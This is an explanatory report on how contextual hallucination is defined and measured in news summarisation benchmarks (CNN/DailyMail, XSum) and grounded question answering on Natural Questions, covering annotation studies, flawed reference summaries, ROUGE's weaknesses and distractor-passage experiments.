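# Measuring contextual hallucination in summarisation and open-domain question answering

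## What contextual hallucination is and why these two tasks are used to study it

A contextual hallucination is a part of a language model's output that contradicts, or is not supported by, the text supplied with the request. Researchers call this text the context. Language models are programs that write by predicting likely continuations of text, and people now often use them to work with documents, such as by summarising a news report or answering a question from a page that a search engine has fetched. Writing that should be based only on the context is called grounded generation. A contextual hallucination is a failure of grounding, even if the statement is true.

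Most measurements of contextual hallucination use two tasks. In one, a model summarises news articles, usually from the CNN/DailyMail or XSum collections. In the other, it answers questions, often from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, and is given a passage of text with each question. In *Lookback Lens*, Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024) used all three collections to build and test a method for detecting hallucinations, and *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) still uses both news collections. Both tasks yield a percentage of bad responses, but these percentages are hard to compare directly because they depend on different choices, starting with what the word "hallucination" covers.

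### The terms, applied to an invented passage

Suppose a model receives this passage, which describes an imaginary event on a real bridge:

> High winds closed the Humber Bridge to lorries at 6 a.m. on Tuesday, after gusts reached 62 miles an hour. Cars kept crossing at a reduced limit of 30 miles an hour. The bridge's operator expected to let lorries back by Wednesday morning. One driver waited nine hours in a lay-by at Hessle.

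When asked for a summary, the model writes, "The Humber Bridge, which opened in 1981 and joins Yorkshire to Norfolk, closed to all traffic on Tuesday because of high winds." When asked how strong the gusts were, it answers, "30 miles an hour."

| Words in the output | Checked against the passage | Checked against the world | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| "closed to all traffic" (summary) | Contradicted: cars kept crossing | False | Intrinsic error |
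| "joins Yorkshire to Norfolk" (summary) | Absent | False: it joins Yorkshire to Lincolnshire | Extrinsic, a false addition |
| "opened in 1981" (summary) | Absent | True | Extrinsic, a true but unsupported addition |
| "30 miles an hour" (answer) | Contradicted: that was the speed limit | False | Intrinsic error |

An intrinsic hallucination misrepresents what the context contains. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the context neither states nor implies. A response is faithful if the context supports all of it, and factual if all of it is true of the world. The opening date is factual but unfaithful. A response can also be faithful but not factual, if the context itself is wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a document that places the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars. A response that repeats this claim is faithful but not factual. If a user asks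 where the Games took place according to the document and the model answers Paris, the answer is unfaithful, even though the Games did take place there.

A faithful answer can use different words from the passage. "About 100 kilometres an hour" would be a faithful answer to the question about the gusts, because it follows from the passage by arithmetic. *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020), from which much later work took these terms, does not count paraphrases or anything a reader can infer from the document as hallucination. It defines a summary as hallucinated if it has at least one span (a continuous stretch of words) that the document does not support.

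Their worked example is a BBC article about Zac Goldsmith's selection as the Conservative candidate for mayor of London. One system called Sadiq Khan, the likely Labour rival, a "former London mayor". This error is intrinsic because the article mentions both Khan and the mayoralty, but the system connected them incorrectly. Another system called the candidate Nigel Goldsmith, although the name Nigel doesn't appear in the article. Two summaries correctly dated the election to 2016, although the article gives no year. One of these was the dataset's human-written reference summary.

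Maynez and colleagues reported no consensus on whether a correct addition, such as the right year, should count as an error. They argued for tolerating such additions because good summary writers draw on background knowledge and readers benefit. The argument for counting them as errors is that someone who reads only the summary cannot tell the right year from the wrong county, since both are stated in the same tone. The paper's annotations give this stricter view some support, because over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. But the systems pretrained on large bodies of general text made the highest share of true additions, so the choice probably matters more for present models than it did for those of 2020. The strict definition of contextual hallucination includes every row of the table.

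### One word, several standards

Researchers also use "hallucination", without a qualifier, to mean many other things. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, trace how its meaning moved from departures from a source to false statements about the world, and then to conflicts with instructions or logic. They also audited the text-based papers with the word in their titles at five major conferences from 2021 to 2025. Only 35% defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error, the definition Kim and colleagues favour.

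The same answer can count as a hallucination under one definition but not another. In *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2026) imagine a model that is given a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street and asked where he lives. It replies that Holmes is fictional and has no real address. A summarisation researcher might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the source, while a researcher in open-domain question answering might accept it as true. Liu and colleagues want researchers to specify, for every evaluation, what counts as the truth, how much of it the model can see, and which source takes precedence when sources conflict. In summarisation, the document counts as the truth, the model can see all of it, and it takes precedence over other sources. When questions come without passages, answers are judged against facts about the real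 world, and the model is given none of them.

That scheme requires useful disclosures, but it counts only claims judged false as hallucinations. A claim that the chosen source neither confirms nor contradicts is labelled "unknown" and does not count. The bridge's opening date could therefore go uncounted under this scheme, whereas the definition used by Maynez and colleagues would count it.

The meanings of "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have also changed. Bang and colleagues redefine an extrinsic hallucination as output inconsistent with the model's training data, and use "intrinsic" for any inconsistency with the input, including content that the input does not support. By these definitions, the 1981 date can hardly be extrinsic, because training data would support it; if it is a hallucination at all, it is intrinsic. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*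 (2026) uses the same definitions and classes all of RAGTruth, a collection of responses in which people marked the words that departed from the supplied text, as intrinsic. An "extrinsic" rate from 2020 and one from 2025 might therefore measure different things. The older sense suits grounded generation better, because a checker can read the document but can seldom read the training data.

### Why supplying the text makes errors checkable

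A wrong answer is hard to diagnose when the model has nothing to read. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, named this setting closed-book question answering, after exams that students must take from memory. The model gets only the question and answers from what it learned in training. If it gets a date wrong, the right date may have been missing from its training text, too rare there for the model to learn, or learned but not produced this time.

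Researchers have to use indirect tests to tell these causes apart. Simhi, Herzig and colleagues (2024), in *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs*, sample five answers to each question. They class the model as not knowing the answer if none is correct, as uncertain between candidates if one to three are, and as knowing it if four or five are. Kim and colleagues recommend trying about ten rephrasings of a question before concluding that the knowledge is inaccessible. Even then, another rephrasing might produce the right answer.

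Supplying the context removes most of this guesswork. The evidence is an article or a few passages that a checker can read in full, and the model had the same evidence. If the passage gives gusts of 62 miles an hour and the model answers 30, missing knowledge cannot be the explanation. Chuang and colleagues reserve "contextual hallucination", their clearer name for what Simhi and colleagues had called open-book hallucination, for cases where the correct facts were in the context and the model still went wrong.

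*NanoKnow* (2026) tested nanochat, a family of language models, on Natural Questions, first closed-book and then with a passage from the models' training data that contained the answer. Accuracy rose sharply for every model when the passage was supplied, and the relative gain was larger for the smaller models. Evidently, a model can fail to recall a fact that was in its training data. Errors that remain when the passage is supplied need an explanation other than failed recall.

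A model that is better at recalling facts is not always better at grounding its responses in a document. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored fifteen models on both skills. OpenAI's o3 scored 57.1% on closed-book questions and 36.2% on grounded responses, while Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 30.7% and 69.9%. Cheng and colleagues selected the closed-book questions for difficulty, so scores cannot be compared across the two tests. The reversed ranking of the two models is better evidence, because harder questions alone would not change which model came out ahead.

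All this assumes that the context holds what the task requires. That is always true of summarisation, where the context is the document to be summarised, but the context for a question may not contain enough to answer it. Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a context sufficient if it contains enough information for a plausible answer. By their count, the context was insufficient in 55.4% of the examples they drew from Musique, a set of questions that require combining several facts. In such cases the model should decline to answer, which is called abstention, but the stronger models in the study often gave a wrong answer instead.

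The same models answered correctly 35–62% of the time when the context was insufficient. Some of those answers may have combined partial clues in the passages with background knowledge. A correct answer that comes from memory, however, is factual but unfaithful to the context, and comparing it with the known answer does not detect the problem. Even when the context is sufficient, a correct answer does not show whether the model used the passage or its memory. To distinguish the two, Simhi and colleagues used questions with altered passages. One passage gives the human chromosome count as 2, so a model that answers 46 is correct but unfaithful to the passage.

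### What a summary tests and what an answer tests

A summary must select from a whole document and compress what it selects, so any part of it can be wrong. The invented summary dropped the qualification "to lorries", which wrongly implied that the bridge was closed to everyone, and added two details from elsewhere. There is no single correct summary to compare against, and the unsupported "2016" in the Goldsmith reference shows that even the human-written version is an unsafe standard. A person or program therefore has to check each claim against the document.

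Jacovi, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard*, contrast long responses, where every claim needs inspection, with short answers, which a checker can compare with a known truth. Under their rule, one unsupported claim fails the entire response, so a longer summary has more chances to fail even if each sentence is equally reliable. Maynez and colleagues chose single-sentence summaries partly because they are easier for annotators to handle. But a short summary such as "The company faced challenges" may be faithful to a financial report and still give the reader almost no information, which is why Jacovi and colleagues disqualify responses that do not properly address the request.

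The answer to a factual question is usually one name, date or number. The dataset often supplies the correct string, which a computer can easily compare with the model's output. That comparison tests correctness, which is close to support but not the same, and it can reject a correct answer because of its wording. Roberts and colleagues read 150 closed-book answers to Natural Questions that the automatic comparison had marked wrong, and judged only 62% of them to be real errors. Twenty differed from the listed answer only in phrasing, and another twenty were answers to questions for which the dataset lacked some of the correct answers. The remaining seventeen were answers to questions that nobody could settle without knowing the date or article behind them. "About 100 kilometres an hour" would also fail such a comparison, although it is faithful to the passage about the bridge.

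### What "open-domain" leaves open

In open-domain question answering, questions can be about anything and come without an accompanying passage. Lee, Chang and Toutanova (2019), in *Latent Retrieval for Weakly Supervised Open Domain Question Answering*, describe the source of evidence as "a modeling choice rather than a part of the task definition". One system may search Wikipedia before it answers, while another may rely entirely on its training.

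In *Natural Questions*, Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues gave the model a whole Wikipedia page with each question, though the page might not contain the answer. Lee and colleagues made an open-domain version by discarding the page and keeping only questions with short answers, of at most five tokens (words or pieces of words). Roberts and colleagues then used the questions closed-book, giving the model nothing to read. The same question can therefore test reading, searching or recall. It tests contextual hallucination only when the model receives passages, as it did in the experiments of Chuang and colleagues. Readers can interpret a hallucination rate on Natural Questions only if its publisher states what text the model was given.

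A measurement of contextual hallucination proceeds in six steps, and a choice at any one of them can move the result:

1. **Material:** choose the articles or questions.
2. **Context:** decide what text the model receives with each request.
3. **Rule:** settle what counts as a hallucination, including whether true additions do.
4. **Labels:** have people or a program apply the rule to the responses.
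5. **Rate:** turn the labels into a number, most often the share of responses that contain at least one hallucination.
6. **Comparison:** set that number beside another, once the earlier choices behind both are known.

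## Choosing news summarisation data: CNN/DailyMail and XSum

Testing summarisation requires articles, and for years it also required a human-written summary of each one to compare with the model's. Commissioning these summaries is slow and expensive, so CNN/DailyMail and XSum instead use news pages on which the publisher had already printed something like a summary. This provides hundreds of thousands of examples, but journalists did not write these texts to be checked against the rest of the article, and many are not fully supported by it.

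### How researchers built the two sets

CNN/DailyMail began as a reading comprehension test for computer programs. Both news sites print a few bullet-point highlights with each story, and in 2015 researchers at DeepMind turned these into questions. *A Thorough Examination of the CNN/Daily Mail Reading Comprehension Task* (Chen, Bolton and Manning, 2016) describes the method, in which a program uses the article to fill in a name removed from a highlight. In 2016 another group joined each story's highlights into a single summary, which turned the set into a summarisation benchmark. *Get To The Point* (See, Liu and Manning, 2017) used a version with 287,226 article-summary pairs for training, 13,368 for validation (checking a system during development) and 11,490 for testing.

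Narayan, Cohen and Lapata (2018), in *Don't Give Me the Details, Just the Summary!*, wanted summaries that a program could not produce by copying sentences. They collected 226,711 archived BBC articles from 2010 to 2017. BBC stories often open with a sentence, usually by the article's author, that says what the story is about, and the code of the web page labels it. Narayan and colleagues cut that sentence out, made it the reference summary and kept the remaining text as the document. They named the result XSum, for "extreme summarisation", and compared it with the two halves of CNN/DailyMail:

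| | CNN | DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Articles | 92,579 | 219,506 | 226,711 |
| Average article length, in words | 761 | 653 | 431 |
| Average summary length, in words | 46 | 55 | 23 |
| Average sentences per summary | 3.6 | 3.9 | 1 |
| Summary words absent from the article | 17% | 17% | 36% |
| Pairs of neighbouring words absent from the article | 54% | 54% | 83% |

In *Newsroom* (2018), which compares several summarisation datasets, the CNN/DailyMail highlights reuse more of the article's words, and in longer unbroken runs, than the summaries in any other set. A system trained on these highlights can therefore learn to copy, and a copied sentence is nearly always faithful.

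XSum uses an article's opening sentence as the reference summary and the rest of the article as the context. This creates a problem because the opening sentence introduces facts that the rest of the story takes for granted. In an example from Narayan and colleagues, the opening reports that a light aircraft made an emergency landing on a beach in Portugal, killing a man and a child. Without that sentence, the article starts with officials saying where "the incident" took place. A reader can piece this event together from later sentences, but if a first name, a job title or a year appeared only in the opening, the reference would contain something that the context lacks.

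### What annotators found in XSum in 2020

Maynez and colleagues measured how often this happens. They drew 500 articles at random from XSum's test set and took five summaries of each: the BBC's own sentence and the outputs of four systems trained on XSum. PtGen is the pointer-generator of See and colleagues, which can copy words from the article as well as choose them from a fixed vocabulary. TConvS2S is the system that Narayan and colleagues published with the dataset. TranS2S was trained only on XSum. BertS2S has the same design but started from a model already trained on a large body of general text.

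Three annotators, trained in two pilot studies, read all 2,500 pairs. They marked each unsupported span and labelled it intrinsic or extrinsic. In the published rates, a summary counts as hallucinated only if all three marked at least one word in common.

| Summaries | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | Either kind | Faithful, or unfaithful but true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PtGen | 19.9% | 63.3% | 75.3% | 27.3% |
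| TConvS2S | 17.7% | 71.5% | 78.5% | 26.9% |
| TranS2S | 19.1% | 68.1% | 79.3% | 25.3% |
| BertS2S | 16.9% | 64.1% | 73.1% | 34.7% |
| BBC references | 7.4% | 73.1% | 76.9% | not assessed |

The human references contained hallucinations about as often as the systems' summaries did. But intrinsic errors were less than half as common in the references as in the best system's output, and some were harmless. For example, a journalist may write "President Obama" when the article mentions Obama and the presidency but not that he is president. Nearly all the problems in the references come from added information that isn't in the article. Maynez and colleagues did not check whether these additions were true, because they presumed that the BBC's sentences were accurate.

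Requiring all three annotators to agree lowers these rates. To check whether the hallucinations were factually true, the annotators looked up every summary with a marked hallucination, which came to 1,869 of the systems' 2,000. The rates in the table account for only about 1,530, so the larger number presumably includes summaries that only one or two annotators had marked. Counting those, about 93% of the systems' summaries contained hallucinations, compared with the published 77%.

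Two other hand checks of XSum's references give lower figures. Tejaswin, Naik and Liu (2021), in *How well do you know your summarization datasets?*, read 200 references from each set and found names or facts that were not in the article in 55% of XSum's references and 18% of CNN/DailyMail's. Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization*, asked crowd workers for a yes-or-no verdict on 100 references from each set, and 63% of the verdicts for XSum and 16% of those for CNN/DailyMail were "unfaithful". The XSum figures range from 55% to 77% because the samples and the rules differ, but all three studies found most of the XSum references unfaithful.

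### How "2016" got into the Goldsmith summaries

The article about Zac Goldsmith shows how such a reference affects a system trained on it. The reference dates the election to 2016, but with the opening sentence removed, the article's only clue to the year is that the mayor, Boris Johnson, would step down "next year". That clue helps only a reader who knows when the BBC published the story.

A version of OpenAI's early GPT model fine-tuned on XSum also produced "2016". In the same sentence, it gave the candidate's name as Zac Goldwin and described him as seeking Labour's nomination. Maynez and colleagues left this system out of the human study because its automatic scores were poor, so its errors do not appear in the table.

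The true year and the false name probably have the same origin. Training raises the probability that a system gives to each word of the reference summary. When the reference contains a year that the article does not, the system can only guess it from similar stories. Over 204,045 training examples, the system learns to include a plausible year, first name or job title in summaries of this style, whether or not the article supplies one.

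Van der Poel, Cotterell and Meister (2022), in *Mutual Information Alleviates Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, report a pattern that fits this account. Using the references that Maynez and colleagues had annotated, they measured how uncertain two XSum-trained systems were about each next word. Both were more uncertain at the first word of an unsupported span than at supported words. BART, for example, averaged 3.1 at those first words and 2.4 at supported words, on a scale where zero means certainty. This correlation does not prove that the references cause the errors. An experiment in *Questioning the Validity of Summarization Datasets and Improving Their Factual Consistency* (2022) gives better evidence because it changed the training data. Automatic checks removed pairs with unsupported references, and systems trained on the remaining pairs wrote more factual summaries.

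Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov (2021), in *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK*, had annotators use the same method to check system summaries of 250 articles from each dataset. They found factual errors in 92% of the XSum summaries and 43% of the CNN/DailyMail summaries. Most of the systems differed between the datasets, which weakens the comparison, but the pointer-generator appeared in both. It made errors in 26% of its summaries after training on CNN/DailyMail and in more than 96% after training on XSum, even though XSum summaries are only one sentence long.

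This result undercuts Maynez and colleagues' inference from their own study that if hallucination is a problem in single-sentence summaries, it must also be a problem in datasets with longer ones, which are harder to write. Longer summaries do leave more room for error, but in these systems the training references mattered far more. Marfurt and Henderson (2022), in *Unsupervised Token-level Hallucination Detection from Summary Generation By-products*, call XSum an outlier for this reason. They relabelled 250 BART summaries from the CNN/DailyMail part of the FRANK study and found hallucinations in 9.2% of them. Pagnoni and colleagues had reported factual errors in 27% of BART's summaries, but they also counted unclear pronouns, faulty links between sentences and grammar so poor that it made a sentence meaningless.

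### Why the old XSum rates do not apply to prompted models

People now use a general language model for summaries by asking for one. The model may have met BBC pages among its training text, but nobody has adjusted it specifically to reproduce 204,045 BBC opening sentences. Zhang and colleagues compared this way of working with the older one. They asked three annotators to judge each summary of 100 articles from each set, and reported the average share of "faithful" verdicts:

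| Source of the summary | CNN/DailyMail | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Instruct Davinci (a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions), request only | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| Instruct Davinci, with five reference summaries as examples | 0.98 | 0.77 |
| Pegasus, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.97 | 0.57 |
| BRIO, fine-tuned on the dataset | 0.94 | 0.58 |
| The dataset's own references | 0.84 | 0.37 |

The two Instruct Davinci rows isolate the cause, because they use the same model and articles and differ only in whether the prompt includes five example articles with their reference summaries. Adding these examples cut faithfulness from 0.97 to 0.77 on XSum but made almost no difference on CNN/DailyMail, whose references are better supported. For the largest GPT-3 model without instruction training, five examples raised faithfulness from 0.76 to 0.99 on CNN/DailyMail and lowered it from 0.80 to 0.69 on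 XSum.

Rates of 73% to 79% therefore describe systems that learned to imitate XSum's references, and are weak evidence of how a model performs when given an XSum article and a plain request for a summary. For newer XSum figures, it is worth checking whether the researchers fine-tuned the model on the dataset or put reference summaries in the prompt, since either would lead the model to imitate the references again.

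Part of Instruct Davinci's high score comes from copying. Zhang and colleagues paid freelance writers to summarise 50 articles from each set in about 50 words and compared their summaries with the model's. The stretches the model copied from the article averaged 12.1 words, against 2.1 for the writers. Annotators rated 98% of the model's summaries faithful in the earlier test and 93% of the writers'. The gap is small, and writers who rephrase more run a greater risk of introducing errors.

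### Defects in the CNN/DailyMail references

CNN/DailyMail's references have a better record, but some contain stray text from the web pages. In *Neural Text Summarization*, Kryściński, Keskar and colleagues (2019) searched for patterns such as links to other articles, placeholder text and leftover page code, and found them in 0.47% of the training pairs, 5.92% of the validation pairs and 4.19% of the test pairs. These flaws are therefore most common in the portions that researchers use for evaluation, with roughly 480 flawed references in the test portion alone. One summary of a story about the footballer Michael Carrick ends with "READ:" and the headline of another article, about a Christmas party.

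*What Have We Achieved on Text Summarization?* (2020) gives further examples, including references with "Click here for..." and teasers that omit the main facts. Even a clean reference can read badly because the highlights were separate bullet points. Zhang and colleagues show a reference about an expensive handbag that names the brand only in its last sentence.

Systems can learn these defects too. Marfurt and Henderson saw summaries with whole sentences unrelated to the article, and thought the way the data was collected was probably the cause. XSum has its own flaws of this sort. Van der Poel and colleagues note that some items are in Gaelic, and Zhang and colleagues found articles that earlier processing had made unreadable. Bad references do harm when researchers train a model on them, use them as examples in a prompt, or score summaries against them, but not when a checker compares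 each new summary with the article alone.

### Why overlap with a reference does not measure faithfulness

The usual score of this kind is ROUGE, which counts the words that a summary shares with its reference. ROUGE-1 counts single words, ROUGE-2 counts pairs of neighbouring words, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order. The score is 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), where *P* is the share of the summary's words that match the reference and *R* is the share of the reference's words that match the summary.

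Suppose the reference for the invented passage about the Humber Bridge is "High winds closed the Humber Bridge to lorries on Tuesday." A summary that changes "lorries" to "cars" matches nine of the reference's ten words and has a ROUGE-1 score of 0.90, although it contradicts the passage. The summary "Lorries could not cross the Humber Bridge because of strong gusts" is faithful, but it shares only four words with the reference and scores 0.38.

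The same happens with real summaries. For the Goldsmith article, PtGen wrote that "UKIP leader Nigel Goldsmith" had become mayor of London. That sentence scored 0.46 on ROUGE-1, well above PtGen's average of 0.30. Systems that included "2016", which the article didn't support, also gained a matching word over systems that correctly left the year out.

Maynez and colleagues compared several automatic scores with their annotators' judgements, using a rank correlation in which 0 means no relation and 1 means perfect agreement. The correlation with faithfulness was 0.20 for ROUGE-1, 0.16 for ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L, and 0.19 for BERTScore, which also gives credit for words of similar meaning. The relation was also weak on CNN/DailyMail, where Kryściński and colleagues had five people rate summaries by 13 systems on 100 articles for consistency with the article. Across all the systems, the linear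 (Pearson) correlation between these ratings and ROUGE was never above 0.08. Kendall's rank correlation was higher, from 0.27 to 0.30, but the researchers still called it weak. Using ten reference summaries per article instead of one made little difference.

On XSum, ROUGE can even rank systems in the wrong order. When Zhang and colleagues compared systems' ROUGE-L scores with human ratings of faithfulness, the correlation was 0.54 on CNN/DailyMail and -0.27 on XSum, where systems that most resembled the references tended to be less faithful. The XSum correlation became positive when they used the freelancers' summaries as references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) also replaces the original references, using cheaper ones written by a language model. Better references make ROUGE more useful, but they cannot solve the problem of the lorries and cars, because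 one wrong word still removes only one match.

The alternative is to compare the summary with the article and ignore the reference. Maynez and colleagues tried an entailment classifier, which estimates whether one text follows from another. Its correlation with the faithfulness verdicts was 0.43, more than twice that of ROUGE. When they used it to pick one of the four systems' summaries for each article, 31.5% of the chosen summaries were faithful, compared with 26.9% for the best single system.

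But a system can pass such a check every time by copying the article's first sentence, which always follows from the article. Maynez and colleagues therefore recommended pairing the check with a score such as ROUGE, which should be low for a copied sentence. This works on XSum, where the first remaining sentence has a ROUGE-1 score of only 0.16. It doesn't work on CNN/DailyMail, where See and colleagues found that copying the first three sentences scored 0.40, slightly more than their best system. News stories put the main facts first, and the highlights repeat them. Readers in a study by Kryściński and colleagues located nearly 60% of the important material in the first third of the article. When a system has a low hallucination rate on CNN/DailyMail, a person or a judge model therefore needs to check separately that its summaries do more than repeat the article's opening.

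### Whether models have already seen the articles

Both sets have been public for years, so current models have probably been trained on many of the articles. It is hard to predict whether this would raise or lower the hallucination rate. A model might reproduce memorised highlights and make fewer errors, or it might add a later fact that the article does not support, such as the winner of the 2016 election.

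*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) provides a partial test. Six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, summarised articles from CNN/DailyMail's training set and more recent articles from a news platform, and annotators marked the unsupported spans in the summaries.

| | CNN/DailyMail | Recent news |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 628 | 315 |
| Summaries | 3,768 | 1,890 |
| Average article length | 648 | 369 |
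| Average summary length | 124 | 89 |
| Summaries with a hallucination | 30.9% | 27.6% |
| Marked spans | 1,474 | 598 |

If familiarity with the articles had reduced hallucination, the older articles should have had the lower rate, but their rate was slightly higher. They were also much longer, which Niu and colleagues suggest may explain the result. Their other figures support this explanation. When they divided the summarisation articles into three equal groups by length, the average number of hallucinated spans per summary rose from 0.29 for the shortest articles to 0.36 for the middle group and 0.44 for the longest. The recent articles averaged 0.32, about what would be expected from their length, although the groups included these articles.

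Summary length also affects the comparison. Dividing the number of marked spans by the total length of the summaries gives about 0.32 per hundred words for CNN/DailyMail and 0.36 for recent news, which reverses the order. The comparison therefore rules out a large benefit from familiarity in those six models, but the difference in length could mask a small one. A better test would match old and new articles by length, ask for summaries of a fixed size, and use current models, since the six date from 2023.

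### What each set is good for now

CNN/DailyMail is the better choice for measuring how often a model misleads readers in ordinary summaries of a few sentences. Its articles are complete, and a longer summary can contain errors that a single sentence cannot, such as a pronoun that refers to the wrong person or two events in the wrong order. Pagnoni and colleagues found that pronoun errors were among the most common on this dataset. Later researchers can also test their methods on the published annotations from FRANK and RAGTruth. The dataset's main weakness is that it doesn't penalise models for copying text from the article.

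XSum suits a test of compression, because a one-sentence summary has to combine facts from different parts of the article. A single sentence is also quick to annotate, and the span labels from 2020 remain useful for testing detectors, as long as researchers don't treat the error rate in them as typical of current models. Researchers who use XSum should state whether they gave the model the article with or without its opening sentence. Without it, the article may lack the story's main facts, and the model will make some additions to fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues put the sentence back in the articles they gave their freelancers.

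Neither set separates strong models well. A 2022 model already scored 0.97 and 0.99 for faithfulness, so a sample of 100 articles cannot show which of two better models is ahead. Zhang and colleagues concluded that tests on single news articles might be reaching their limits. Newer document sets can include articles published after a model was trained, as well as longer texts from fields such as law, where the main points are not all at the top. Vectara, which publishes hallucination rates for current models, has also moved to a newer set of articles. Newer documents help only temporarily, because later models can train on them once they are public.

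## Turning open-domain questions into a test of grounding: Natural Questions

In a summarisation test, the article being summarised is the context. Natural Questions pairs each question with a Wikipedia page, but researchers can cut that page down to a paragraph, replace it with search results or edit its facts. These choices test different abilities, so hallucination rates on the same questions can differ widely.

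### From search queries to short answers

Kwiatkowski and colleagues built Natural Questions from queries people had typed into Google. An annotator received each query with a Wikipedia page from the search results and marked a long answer, usually a paragraph, and where possible a short answer such as a name or a date. If the page had no answer, the annotator marked nothing. Lee and colleagues give the example "What does the zip in zip code stand for?", with the short answer "Zone Improvement Plan".

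The people who typed these queries did not know the answers. By contrast, the question writers for SQuAD, an older reading test, had the passage in front of them and repeated many of its words, which makes the answers easier to find by matching words alone. Real queries also have a drawback, because the annotators needed an automatic tool to help them find the answers. Lee and colleagues say this can bias a dataset moderately towards whatever the tool returns.

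Their open-domain version, without the pages, has 79,168 questions for training, 8,757 for development and 3,610 for testing. They left out long answers because these tend to be extracts from a page, which a system would be unlikely to reproduce word for word. Under the exact match rule, a response counts as correct if it is identical to one of the listed answers after small adjustments such as ignoring capital letters.

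To test grounding with these questions, researchers have to supply a text again. The obvious choice is the gold passage, the one known to contain the answer, which here is the annotators' long answer. *DisentQA* (Neeman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022) reports that only 35% of the original examples have both a gold passage and a short answer.

### Correct answers and supported answers

One of the questions is "Who did US fight in world war 1?" Its gold passage says that the United States declared war on Germany in April 1917. Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, made a second version of the passage in which "Taiwan" replaces "Germany". With these two passages, a model's answer can be correct or incorrect, and supported or unsupported, in every combination:

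| Country named in the passage | Model's answer | Correct? | Supported by the passage? | Exact match with "Germany"? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | Germany | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Taiwan | Germany | Yes | No | Yes |
| Taiwan | Taiwan | No | Yes | No |
| Germany | France | No | No | No |

Exact match with the dataset's answer gives full credit to a model that ignored the altered passage and answered from memory. It also scores the faithful answer "Taiwan" no higher than the baseless "France". The same undeserved credit goes unnoticed when a search returns passages without the answer and the model supplies it from memory.

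Longer responses cause a different problem, because matching them against a listed answer can score an unsupported addition the same as a few harmless extra words. *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (Adlakha et al., 2023) gives the question "Where are One Direction from?", with the listed answer "London, England". GPT-3.5 replied that the band are from London, England, and added a connection to Mullingar that is correct but absent from the supplied passage. Exact match gives this response zero, but it would also give zero to "One Direction are from London, England". A looser rule that accepts any response containing the listed answer would pass both.

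Adlakha and colleagues had annotators judge 1,200 responses from four models to questions from three datasets, including Natural Questions, where the supplied passages included the gold one. The annotators judged 961 responses correct, but only 22% of those passed exact match. The researchers also examined 448 correct responses that shared few words with the listed answer, and 61% of them were simply more elaborate.

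They preferred recall, here the share of the listed answer's words that appear in the response. It averaged 0.85 for correct responses and 0.23 for incorrect ones. Switching from exact match to recall reverses a ranking on Natural Questions. FiD, a system trained on the dataset, scored 46.6% on exact match while Llama-2 scored 0.6%, but Llama-2 scored higher on recall, 59.3% to 54.5%.

Recall still doesn't account for the rest of the response. To assess that, Adlakha and colleagues gave the models only the gold passage and had annotators check whether it supported each response. The passage fully supported 85.3% of the 544 responses, partly supported 9% and did not support 5.7% at all. About one response in seven therefore contained something unsupported, even though the models were given only a relevant passage.

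To score whole datasets, they used K-Precision, the share of a response's words that occur in the passage. Flan-T5 scored 94.0% on Natural Questions and Llama-2 only 69.4%, although Llama-2 had the higher recall. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between correctness and faithfulness. Style probably explains part of the gap, because K-Precision also falls when a model rephrases the passage or adds linking words. K-Precision can also miss plain errors. The wrong answer about gusts on the Humber Bridge, "30 miles an hour", scores 100% because every word is in the passage. K-Precision had a rank correlation of 0.50 with the annotators' verdicts, so it is a rough guide to them.

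### The gold passage alone and among distractors

If a model receives only the gold passage, its errors cannot come from choosing the wrong passage. Adding distractors, which are passages that do not contain the answer, also tests whether the model can find the right one. *Lost in the Middle* (Liu, Lin et al., 2023) tested both arrangements on 2,655 Natural Questions items whose long answer was a paragraph. For distractors, it used the Wikipedia passages that a search ranked as most relevant to the question, excluding any that contained a listed answer. A response counted as correct if it contained any listed answer.

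| Model | No passage | Gold passage alone | Gold 1st of 20 | Gold 10th of 20 | Gold 20th of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 56.1% | 88.3% | 75.8% | 53.8% | 63.2% |
| Claude-1.3 | 48.3% | 76.1% | 59.9% | 56.8% | 60.1% |
| MPT-30B-Instruct | 31.5% | 81.9% | 53.7% | 52.2% | 56.3% |
| LongChat-13B (16K) | 35.0% | 83.4% | 68.6% | 55.3% | 55.0% |

Adding nineteen distractors to the gold passage lowered every model's accuracy by at least 12 percentage points, wherever the gold passage stood. With the gold passage in tenth place, GPT-3.5-Turbo did worse than it did closed-book, with no passages at all. The other three models stayed above their closed-book scores, but all four did better with the gold passage first than tenth. Random Wikipedia passages lowered accuracy less than relevant distractors did, though the gold passage's position still affected the results.

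These accuracy figures don't show what the wrong answers were. A model that names the wrong physicist may have taken the name from a distractor, which is in the context but doesn't answer the question, or it may have invented the name or recalled it from training. To tell these cases apart, someone has to check the response against all twenty passages, which is much more work than checking it against one.

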